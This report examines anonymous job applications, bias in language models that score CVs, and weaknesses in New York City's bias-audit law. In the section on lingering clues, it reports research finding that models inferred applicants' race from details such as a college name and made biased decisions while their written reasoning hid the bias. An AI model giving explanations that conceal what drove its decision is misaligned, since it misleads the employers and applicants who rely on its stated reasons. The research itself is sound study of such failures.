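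The two reasons overlap, since making allowances is one way of being well disposed, but they have different implications for a compulsory scheme. If the firms' goodwill fully explained the result, blinding might help under compulsion, because the scheme would then include employers who discriminate. If the main problem was lost context, compulsion would spread that problem to more firms. The trial couldn't settle this because it did not blind any of the firms that declined to take part.

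Women did get more interviews under anonymity when they competed with men for a job, according to a 2012 version of the study. The Connexion also reported that recruiters became less inclined to recruit people of their own sex, and young recruiters less inclined to recruit young people. Even so, the French government abandoned the policy in 2015.

In 2016, the Australian government's behavioural economics team (BETA) tested whether the country's public service discriminated when shortlisting job applicants. Public servants from 14 organisations assessed invented applicants for a senior job, either with or without details of sex, race and ethnicity, according to IZA World of Labor's review of blinding trials, *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*. BETA reported in 2017, in *Going blind to see more clearly*, that participants who saw these details were 2.9% more likely to shortlist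 women and 3.2% less likely to shortlist men than those who didn't. They were also 5.8% more likely to shortlist minority men and 8.6% more likely to shortlist minority women. BETA advised caution about blinding because it would have removed this advantage. However, the applicants were hypothetical, so favouring a minority candidate had no real consequences for participants, and real panels may do so less.

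In 2017, Canada's federal government ran a pilot with 17 organisations. Officials randomly decided whether managers screened redacted or ordinary applications from outside candidates. The Public Service Commission reported in 2018 that redaction had neither helped nor harmed applicants from visible minorities.

The effects of anonymous applications can vary even within one pilot. Eight organisations, including Deutsche Telekom and L'Oréal, volunteered for a German trial that began in 2010. The country's anti-discrimination agency told The Local that women and people with a migration background had a better chance of an interview when their applications were anonymous. In an IZA World of Labor review, Ulf Rinne, who co-wrote a study of the pilot, describes results consistent with three different starting points: discrimination, equal treatment, and preference for the under-represented group.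 The agency's summary fits only the departments that had been discriminating. Rinne also describes a small experiment with postdoctoral positions at a European economics institute that wanted to appoint more women, where anonymity lowered women's chances of an interview.

### Auditions and conference papers

Recruiters who read a blinded CV still judge people by their past, which may reflect earlier discrimination. Some selectors can instead judge the work itself. In the best-known case, American symphony orchestras began putting a screen between the musician and the jury, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. Goldin and Rouse (2000) collected orchestra rosters and audition records. Orchestras adopted screens at different times and for different rounds, and many musicians auditioned repeatedly, so Goldin and Rouse could compare the same person's results with and without a screen. They estimated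 that a screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50%.

The evidence behind that figure is too weak to prove that blinding works, though people often cite it as proof. In simple averages, women often did worse relative to men with a screen than without one. Goldin and Rouse attributed this to screens drawing in women who were less accomplished on average. Their favourable result therefore depends on the smaller number of musicians who auditioned both with and without a screen. In their abstract, they note large standard errors and "one persistent effect in the opposite direction", which was in the semi-final round.

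In 2019 the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen and the statistician Andrew Gelman argued that the estimates were too noisy to support the claims people based on them. Gelman also could not work out from the published tables where the 50% figure came from. The study is still modest evidence that screens helped women in early rounds, but it gives little indication of how much.

CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025) describes a trial at a major international conference in which some reviewers assessed submissions without seeing authors' names. Blinding removed the gap in acceptance rates between students and senior researchers, and it narrowed the gap in scores between more and less highly ranked institutions. Blind scores predicted later citations and publications as well as the other scores did. This may be because a paper is easier to judge without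 knowing who wrote it than a CV is without knowing whose it is. Career stage and institutional prestige are not protected characteristics, so the trial provides little direct evidence about discrimination by race or sex.

### What made the difference

| Trial | Who chose to take part | Effect on interviews | Effect on job offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gothenburg, 2004–06 | Two districts that volunteered | Women and non-Western applicants gained about 8 points each | Women gained 6–7 points, non-Western applicants nothing |
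| Nijmegen, 2006–07 | Nobody, as the city assigned departments | Gap closed, mostly through a lower majority rate | None detected, with very few offers |
| France, 2009–11 | 62% of the firms invited | Minority gap widened from 2.4 to 13 points | Minority gap widened by 3.7 points |
| Helsinki, 2020 | Nobody, as the city chose job titles | Applicants with foreign names gained about 5 points | Similar or larger gain, from incomplete records |

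Blinding helped most where recruiters had been discriminating and the employer, not the recruiter, decided to hide the names. It did harm where recruiters had been favouring the group it was meant to help. An employer can find out which case applies by comparing interview rates for similarly qualified applicants from different groups before it hides anything. This takes less work than blinding, but few employers seem to do it.

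A voluntary scheme will miss much of the discrimination if the companies that discriminate most stay out of it. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to more than a hundred large American companies. A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. When Helsinki made blinding optional in 2021, the managers who chose it were younger than other managers, less likely to be women and more likely to speak Finnish. Kanninen and colleagues could not tell whether these managers were also more or less likely to discriminate.

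J-PAL concludes that governments should test compulsory blinding, because the average firm discriminates. Rinne thinks the evidence does not justify compulsion in every context. The Helsinki and Nijmegen pilots come closest to testing compulsion, since managers there had little choice, and their results favour J-PAL's view. But both employers were city governments, and each pilot had few minority hires.

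Whether a gain from anonymous applications lasts through the interview probably depends on why recruiters had been rejecting people. A recruiter who wrongly assumes that applicants with foreign names speak the language badly will discover the mistake at the interview, but one who dislikes foreigners can still reject them there. Bøg and Kranendonk read the Dutch results as a sign of mistaken assumptions rather than dislike, because minority applicants who reached the interview did about as well as others, though only 18 minority applicants got that far. Applicants with foreign names kept their gain in Helsinki, but non-Western applicants in Gothenburg lost theirs. The trials are too few and too small to show which outcome is typical.

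Hiding one detail can also make recruiters rely more on another. Many American states and cities have stopped employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. J-PAL describes a study in which discrimination against Black applicants increased after such a ban. The researchers suggest that employers who could no longer see individual records assumed that Black applicants were more likely to have a criminal record. Blinding hides race instead, but recruiters still rely more on the details they can see. In Gothenburg, having the education requested in the advertisement counted for more once names and covering letters were removed.

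According to Rinne, staff who black out identifying details on finished applications find it slow, costly and prone to error. A standard form that never asks for those details costs little once it is designed, and it makes applicants easier to compare. The form didn't seem to put applicants off in the German pilot.

### Removing names from CVs that language models score

Employers increasingly use language models for the first reading of CVs. A language model is software trained on large amounts of text that can follow written instructions such as "score this applicant from 0 to 100". Names are easy to hide from this software, and researchers can test at little expense whether a name affects its assessment by submitting the same CV thousands of times under different names.

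Both the results and the group that benefits differ from model to model. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers and rank CVs by how closely they match a job description. They compared more than 500 CVs with a similar number of job descriptions. The models favoured white-associated names in 85% of the tests and female-associated names in 11%. Hiding names from these models would have helped Black applicants and women.

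Chat models from the same period gave different results. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, but they gave Black men lower scores than white men. At a given cut-off score, these differences changed the probability of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. A one-point difference is small for an individual applicant, but it applies to every application that an employer scores with the same model.

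Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, tested the effect of removing names. He gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 occupations, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and swapped the names so that each CV appeared under both. The models chose the candidate with the woman's name about 57% of the time. When he replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", several models tended to prefer A. When he also alternated the labels, men and women did equally well. Removing names therefore worked, but an employer would also have to correct for any arbitrary preference for a label.

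All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones. The favoured group changed between kinds of model within about a year, so the figures are a poor guide to any system an employer would buy now. They are better evidence that employers cannot assume they know which group a model favours.

### The clues that remain

Removing the names made Rozado's CVs neutral because the names were the only difference he had created. Real CVs from men and women differ in many other ways. In *Gendered Language in Resumes and its Implications for Algorithmic Bias in Hiring*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2022) trained models on 709,000 CVs from IT firms to predict the applicant's sex. After they removed names and other explicit markers, hobbies and some gendered wording, a simple model based only on word frequency still ranked a random woman's CV as more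 likely to be a woman's than a random man's about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A more sophisticated model did so 80% of the time.

Language models sometimes act on their guesses about an applicant's group. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that models could infer race from clues such as the college on a CV, and that their decisions then became biased. (Morehouse College in Atlanta, for instance, is a historically Black college for men.) The models' written reasoning gave no sign of the bias, so a recruiter reading the explanation for a rejection would have found only ordinary remarks about skills and experience.

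An employer could also remove college names, as Helsinki did, but it would lose information it may have good reason to want. Educational background can be a source of bias in its own right. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) found that newer models had become less biased by sex and race, but that their bias about educational background remained significant. Each deletion makes a CV less revealing but less useful, and no list of deletions can be complete, because ordinary words can be clues to a candidate's identity.

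### Instructing a model to be fair, or editing it

Instead of hiding group membership, an employer can tell the model to ignore it. In early tests in 2023, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, greatly reduced discrimination in Claude 2.0 by wording prompts carefully, for example by reminding the model that discrimination is illegal.

Karvonen and Marks found that instructions against bias can fail in realistic hiring conditions. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several models whose internals are public. The instructions worked in simple tests. The researchers then added details that a real employer would probably include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates for otherwise identical candidates differed by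 up to 12%, despite the instructions against bias. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

US law also forbids discrimination against white and male applicants, even if an employer that wants more diversity may not mind bias in that direction. The finding also affects how much to trust a fairness claim, because a vendor could test its model with a short prompt, find no bias, and sell it to customers whose longer prompts bring the bias back.

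Karvonen and Marks then changed the model's internal calculations. When a language model reads a text, it represents what it has read as long lists of numbers, which researchers call activations. If the activations for texts about Black people differ on average from those for texts about white people, the difference between the two averages gives a direction that roughly corresponds to race. Suppose h is the model's activation at some point while it reads a CV, and v is that direction, scaled to length 1. The product v·h then measures how far the activation leans towards one group. The method, affine concept editing, replaces h with

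h′ = h − (v·h − c)v

where c is a fixed value, such as the midpoint between the two groups' averages. After the edit, v·h′ equals c for every applicant. Later steps in the model can no longer tell applicants apart along that direction, whether the clue was a name or a college.

Karvonen and Marks found the directions for race and sex with a simple artificial dataset, and the edit still worked on CVs in the realistic settings. It reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5% in every case, and usually below 1%. The models' general performance fell only slightly. This is a more thorough form of blinding, because it acts on what the model has inferred as well as on what the CV contains. But it removes only the directions that researchers look for, so they would have to find separate ones for age or disability. A model might also represent some information about race or sex in ways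 that the edit misses.

The edit also requires access to the model's internals, which an employer has if it runs an open model on its own computers. An employer that sends CVs to a commercial model through the developer's service can only redact the text and word the instructions carefully, and Karvonen and Marks found that both methods can leave bias in place.

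## Bias audits: what is calculated and what is left out

A bias audit compares a hiring system's outcomes, such as who is selected, between groups of applicants. The auditor needs only the system's decisions and the applicants' group membership, so an audit can cover a commercial scoring tool whose workings are secret.

People also use the word "audit" for other activities, which differ in who does the work and who controls the findings:

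| Activity | Who does it | What they can see | Who decides what becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | The developer's or employer's own staff | Everything the firm has | The firm |
| Bias audit | Usually an outside auditor whom the firm hires | The data the firm supplies, sometimes more | The firm, unless a law requires publication |
| Certification | A body that checks firms against a standard | Procedures and records | The body announces who holds a certificate |
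| Outside investigation | Journalists, academics, campaigners | What any user can see, unless the firm cooperates | The investigators |

Certification concerns a firm's procedures more than its results. *Certification audit*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, describes the purpose of such an audit as certifying the client's management system. A vendor could be certified for how it reviews its models even if one of them had an impact ratio of 0.67. Outside investigators can publish such a ratio if they find it, but they often have to work without the firm's data. Kline, Rose and Walters, for example, investigated large American companies from outside by sending them fictitious applications.

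### First, second and third parties

Auditors in other industries classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the firm. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the conventional definitions. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier, or hires someone to do so, typically to check that the supplier is keeping to its contract. In a third-party audit, a supposedly independent organisation audits the firm, typically against a fixed standard. ISO (2025), the international standards body, uses similar categories in its draft auditing guidelines and lists certification under third-party audits.

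Not all AI researchers use these definitions. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) defines a second-party auditor as a contractor working for the developer and a third-party auditor as one with no contract with the developer. A consultancy that a software vendor hires to audit its hiring tool is a third-party auditor under the first definitions but a second-party auditor under the paper's. An employer can therefore learn little about an auditor's independence from a vendor's claim to have had a "third-party audit".

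The reliability of an audit depends partly on who chose and paid the auditor, what the auditor could see, and who controlled publication. An auditor who depends on a firm for future work has a reason to judge it leniently. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) lists possible safeguards, including banning auditors from selling the firm other services, making them legally liable for false assurances, and having the government select them. Control of publication can matter just as much. Raji and colleagues argue that a company can manipulate even hired consultants' work if it controls how the results are released. They cite the consultancy ORCAA's audit of HireVue, which sells hiring software.

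### What New York City's law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) is one of the first laws to require bias audits. It bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has audited the tool within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and set out the detailed requirements in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

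An employer first has to decide whether the law covers its tool. The tool must use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation. A computer must have chosen at least some of the inputs and their weights, so a points formula that a manager wrote by hand is not covered. The employer must also rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that gave the score 40% of the weight and a recruiter's reading of the CV 60% would probably not need an audit.

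The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, must not work for the employer or the vendor, and must have no significant financial interest in either. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the department's answers to common questions, explains that the department does not approve auditors and that a vendor may arrange an audit of its own tool. The employer is still responsible for making sure an audit has been done.

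The auditor normally uses historical data, meaning records from the tool's actual use, which may come from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The auditor may not guess applicants' race or sex from other information. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead and must explain why. The department has not defined statistical significance or set any standard for test data.

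That freedom has led to some meaningless audits. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, covers 116 audits that employers and vendors had published under the law. About a sixth of them used test data, and in some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random, so the scores contained no information about how the tool treats anyone.

The auditor calculates a rate for each group. If the tool selects people or sorts them into classes, this is the selection rate. If the tool gives scores, this is the scoring rate, the share of the group scoring above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then uses this rate to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

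The combined categories can reveal disparities that the separate ones hide. In one of the department's illustrations, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The share scoring above the median is 54.3% for men and 44.7% for women, a ratio of 0.82, which would meet the four-fifths mark. But the share is 75% for Hispanic men and only 25% for Asian women, a ratio of 0.33. One of these groups has just 16 people and the other 12, and groups that small often produce extreme ratios by chance. The rules do not require the auditor to check for this.

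The median is a questionable dividing line because few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose a tool scores 600 people from group A and 400 from group B, and half of each group scores above the median. The published ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them are from group A, the selection rates are 13.3% for group A and 5% for group B, and the ratio is 0.38. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores.

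The auditor may omit the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and still publish the category's size and rate. Applicants whose race or sex is unknown do not count towards any ratio. The auditor must report how many there are, but does not have to report how often the tool selected them.

The employer must then publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, and the rates and ratios. It must keep these on its website until at least six months after it last used the tool. At least ten business days before using such a tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The employer does not have to offer a different selection process, but if it does, the notice must explain how to request it.

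Neither the law nor the rules set a minimum impact ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 meets the audit requirement just as one that publishes 0.95 does. The department confirms that the law does not require "any specific actions based on the results". Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a low published ratio could help someone bring a claim under them. When a vendor advertises that its tool "passed" a New York audit, the vendor or the auditor set the pass mark. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that awarded passes even where most applicants' demographic data were missing, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had given a fail.

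### How a clean audit can hide a disparity

The department's answers also allow employers to pool records from different types of job. An invented example shows what can go wrong. An employer uses one tool to screen for warehouse and office jobs:

| | Group A: applicants | Group A: selected | Group B: applicants | Group B: selected | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 150 | 90 (60%) | 200 | 100 (50%) | 0.83 |
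| Office | 450 | 90 (20%) | 200 | 20 (10%) | 0.5 |
| Both jobs | 600 | 180 (30%) | 400 | 120 (30%) | 1.0 |

In both jobs, group B applicants are less likely to be selected than group A applicants, yet the pooled ratio is exactly 1. This happens because the tool selects most warehouse applicants and few office applicants, and half of group B applied for warehouse jobs, compared with a quarter of group A. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

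The office disparity is too large to put down to chance. A common check is the two-sample z-test. If two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂ have selection rates s₁ and s₂, and p is the rate for both groups together, then

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

By convention, a z of at least 1.96 counts as statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, less than one time in twenty. For the office jobs, s₁ is 0.20, s₂ is 0.10 and p is 0.169, so z is about 3.1. For the warehouse jobs, z is about 1.9, just below the threshold.

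Pooling can also create a disparity that does not exist within any job. If the tool selected 60% of warehouse applicants and 20% of office applicants in both groups, but a quarter of group A and half of group B applied for warehouse jobs, the pooled rates would be 30% for group A and 40% for group B. Group A's ratio would be 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold.

Readers of a published audit usually cannot separate the pooled data. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits they examined, and often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

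### Four million applications to one vendor's tools

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, provides evidence that pooling hides real disparities. It uses records from pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants through online games. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics had 30 days to review the paper and could request the removal of confidential information, but it could not veto the findings.

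The games measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model gave every applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. The employer made the final decision, but applicants without a recommendation were unlikely to get any further.

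The researchers calculated impact ratios for all applications together, then for each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's ratio was below 0.8 and the z-test was significant. Across hundreds of tests, some will look significant by chance, so they used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which holds the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5%.

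| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 of 772 | 47 of 883 | 6 of 748 | 4 of 877 |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Every pooled ratio was well above four-fifths. But about one position in ten had adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. If Black and Asian applicants to each flagged position had been recommended at the same rate as its most-favoured group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward. Without the correction for multiple tests, the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants rises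 from 82 to 136. Disparities between men and women were rare.

Adverse impact on Black applicants also varied by type of work, appearing in 17% of the 48 computing and mathematical positions but only 3% of the 64 sales positions. About half of all the positions had no occupation code. Even combining positions into occupations hid the adverse impact almost everywhere.

The vendor's own researchers had earlier published pooled results and reported no disparity that would attract legal scrutiny. Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* that the new study's objection is to the decision to pool the results, not to the arithmetic. Pymetrics' owner, Harver, did not respond to his request for comment. Some news coverage said the tools had passed bias audits, which is true of the vendor's own analyses. The new study's data end before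 New York began enforcing its law in July 2023, so it did not compare the tools with their New York audits, but it does show that they would have appeared unbiased under a calculation the city permits.

The researchers had no information on race for about 60% of applicants. They think their figures are too low as a result, because the analysis leaves out many affected applicants and any position where fewer than 30 people stated their race. The counts probably are too low, but the ratios could be too high or too low if people who decline to state their race do better or worse in the games than those who answer. Many applicants also lived outside the United States, and London was the most common city in the data. The US four-fifths rule is therefore only a benchmark here, and the flagged positions are not findings of unlawful discrimination.

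The study also can't establish why the disparities arose. The models did not use applicants' names or CVs, and pymetrics said it tried to remove bias from each one. In an interview with Smith (2026) for *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Sarah Bana, one of the study's lead researchers, guessed that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and people who have been poor may well play more cautiously. She also suspected that the employees used to train the models were not very diverse. These efforts to remove bias during development evidently did not ensure balanced results among later applicants.

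### What remains missing when each job has its own ratio

Calculating ratios by position would fix the pooling problem with little extra work where there are enough applicants. Several other omissions would remain, some of them harder to fix.

**Age and disability.** New York requires ratios only for the sex and race categories in the headcount that larger employers send to the federal government. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a current lawsuit by Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker who says that companies using software from Workday turned him down for more than 100 jobs. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability, but a New York audit would provide figures relevant only to the race claim.

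Leaving out age is a serious omission but easy to fix, because an auditor who knew applicants' ages could compare those over and under 40 in the same way as men and women. Disability is harder to audit because a single ratio for all disabled applicants could hide differences between them. A timed game, for example, might penalise someone with a hand tremor but have no effect on someone who is deaf. It would probably be more useful to examine what the test demands and offer another way to take it.

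An auditor can calculate the impact ratio without knowing whether the people selected were good at the job. This is useful because nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed. But as *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out, equal ratios do not show that a model evaluates qualifications accurately. A tool that chose applicants by tossing a coin would have a ratio close to 1 in any large sample.

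The lack of evidence that a tool works is probably the most serious omission for anyone who takes a clean audit as a sign of quality. A poor ratio triggers the federal requirement to validate a tool, so an employer with a good ratio may never look for that evidence. Outside researchers often can't supply it either. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well the pymetrics models predicted success at work, so they could not say whether a less discriminatory alternative would have served employers as well.

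A bias audit covers only the people the tool assessed, so it leaves out people who never applied. If an advertisement brings in 600 applicants from group A and 40 from group B, and the tool selects 30% of each, the ratio of the selection rates is 1, although the employer selects 180 people from one group and 12 from the other. Research summarised in *Applied and Filtered* (2026) shows that such an imbalance can arise without the employer intending it, because the systems that decide who sees an online job advertisement can reproduce an occupation's existing split between men and women. New York's law does not cover tools that search for candidates or invite them to apply.

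The omission could matter more than anything that happens at the scoring stage, but readers can partly detect it. The published summary must give the number of applicants in each category, which a reader could compare with the local workforce. Pooling also prevents this comparison, because the numbers then cover applicants to many employers.

A recruiter who receives a balanced list of recommendations can still pick mostly from one group, and an audit of the tool's output would not detect this. How much this matters depends on the number of applicants. The positions in the pymetrics data drew an average of 2,404 applications each, far too many to read, so the tool's rejections were mostly final and an audit would have covered the stage that eliminated most applicants. In smaller pools, recruiters look further down the list. Bommasani and colleagues cite one study in which between 18% and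 31% of applicants ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist. They also cite research in which people working from algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people deciding alone, and other research in which the algorithms led employers to better or less conventional candidates. An employer can check for this by recalculating the ratio for interviews and for offers, using only data it already needs for the audit.

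Group ratios also cannot show whether a vendor's tools keep rejecting the same people. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so people who applied to a second client were often judged on the same results again. Bommasani and colleagues compared how often people were rejected for every position they applied to with how often this would have happened if the decisions had been independent. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. However many positions people applied to, total rejection was more common than it would have been with independent decisions. In a simulation, applicants had to try 25 positions to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

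Few people in the data were exposed to this, since 84% applied only once. It would affect many more if a handful of vendors screened applicants for most large employers, and each vendor could meet New York's requirements without anyone noticing it.

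## Evidence on what bias audits have changed

A law that requires bias audits can fail because employers don't have the audits done, or because they have them done and go on selecting people as before. Researchers know much more about the first problem than the second, and nearly all of their evidence comes from New York City's law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023.

### How many employers published an audit

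For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for bias audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, they checked the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers had published both. Most of the employers in the sample had hired Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about shops, warehouses or restaurants.

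An audit rate of 5% does not prove widespread lawbreaking, because an employer that publishes nothing may have no tool that the law covers. The law covers only tools that weigh heavily enough in the decision. Each employer judges whether its own tool does, so two employers could buy the same tool and reach opposite conclusions. Applicants have no formal way to challenge an employer's judgement.

Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing from an employer. It may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may be withholding an audit. It may email its notices to applicants, which the law allows, or may have posted everything somewhere the students didn't look. Some of these are violations and others are not, and outsiders can't tell which applies. The 5% is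 therefore a publication rate, and the share of covered employers that obey the law is unknown.

The researchers also emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs, which avoids the audit requirement without breaking the law. Another had published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered, so a published audit does not prove that the law applied.

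### Audits that employers paid for and did not publish

Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from published audits, only nine were below 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, but employers with worse results may also have kept them private.

Employers have a financial reason not to publish an audit. The largest fine for a single violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year. A discrimination claim based on a low published ratio could cost far more, and the city's law offers no protection against such a claim, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the fine.

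For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other people who worked with the law in its first months. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it, and some thought many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below the four-fifths mark. Wright and colleagues also learned of one employer that had taken down an audit with low ratios in two categories. The employer did not reply to their questions, and it may have stopped using the tool. These accounts don't show how many audits are missing, but they are a good reason not to treat the published ones as typical.

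The interviews also gave reasons to doubt the quality of some audits. The vendor usually holds the data, but the law binds only the employer, so auditors had to negotiate for access, sometimes despite non-disclosure agreements. One auditor said the city's guidance on choosing data was so loose that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that gave "stellar results". Others said auditors still inferred race and sex from names, which the rules forbid. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split, because the national population is about half female. If the client assigned a sex to individual applicants on that basis, the ratio would be near 1 however the tool treated women.

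Most interviewees approved of the law's aims but thought it worked badly. Those who had followed its drafting blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers for narrowing the definition of a covered tool.

### What the published audits contain

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published an audit. By an industry estimate, more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software would fall outside the law.

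Their results look worse than the earlier ones, since 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. A full audit has up to 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and fourteen for the combinations), and a single low one puts the audit in the 53%. If low ratios occurred at random and were as rare as Wright and colleagues found, about four audits in ten would still contain one. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall; they were all in the results by race or in the combined categories, where groups are smaller and chance matters more.

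Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and in several the applicants left out far outnumbered those counted. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If s of the a applicants known to be in a group were selected, and x applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

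Suppose a tool selects 180 of 600 applicants from group A (30%) and 104 of 400 from group B (26%). The published ratio of group B's rate to group A's is 0.87. If another 200 applicants did not state their group, group B's true rate could be anywhere from 17% to 51%, and its ratio from 0.58 to 1.69. The lower figures apply if all 200 belonged to group B and were rejected, and the upper figures if all 200 belonged to group B and were selected.

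On this calculation, 70% of the ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that these are extreme cases, because the people who don't answer are unlikely all to belong to one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants were divided between groups in the same proportions as the known ones, 28% of the ratios could still have been below 0.8. A ratio slightly above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence if it leaves out many applicants.

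In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the ratio is calculated correctly. The auditors had evidently disagreed about which group to compare the others with. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires employers to disclose it.

### The state's audit of the city's enforcement

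New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly in response to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review concluding that the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 was ineffective.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients, reports that the city department enforcing the law found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. State auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations. The department had an investigation workbook and an agreement with the city's technology office for expert help, but used neither in judging these cases.

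One company could have had several of the 17 problems, so the figure doesn't show that more than half of the 32 companies broke the law. All 32 were chosen from lists of employers with published audits, which Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made. The comparison therefore shows how closely the city read the audits it already had, but it provides no evidence about employers that hadn't published any.

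The state also tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline. Three-quarters of the test calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. DCI carries out many of the New York bias audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

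The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. Applicants seldom know that software has scored them, let alone whether the law covers it, and a complaint made by telephone would probably have been misrouted.

Of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, the department accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking, closer reviews of audits, and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the state had found. Those refusals matter more than the promises, because better handling of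 complaints does little about employers that never publish an audit. (Wright and colleagues had thought that the department lacked the power to investigate on its own initiative. The state auditors concluded that it had the power and rarely used it.)

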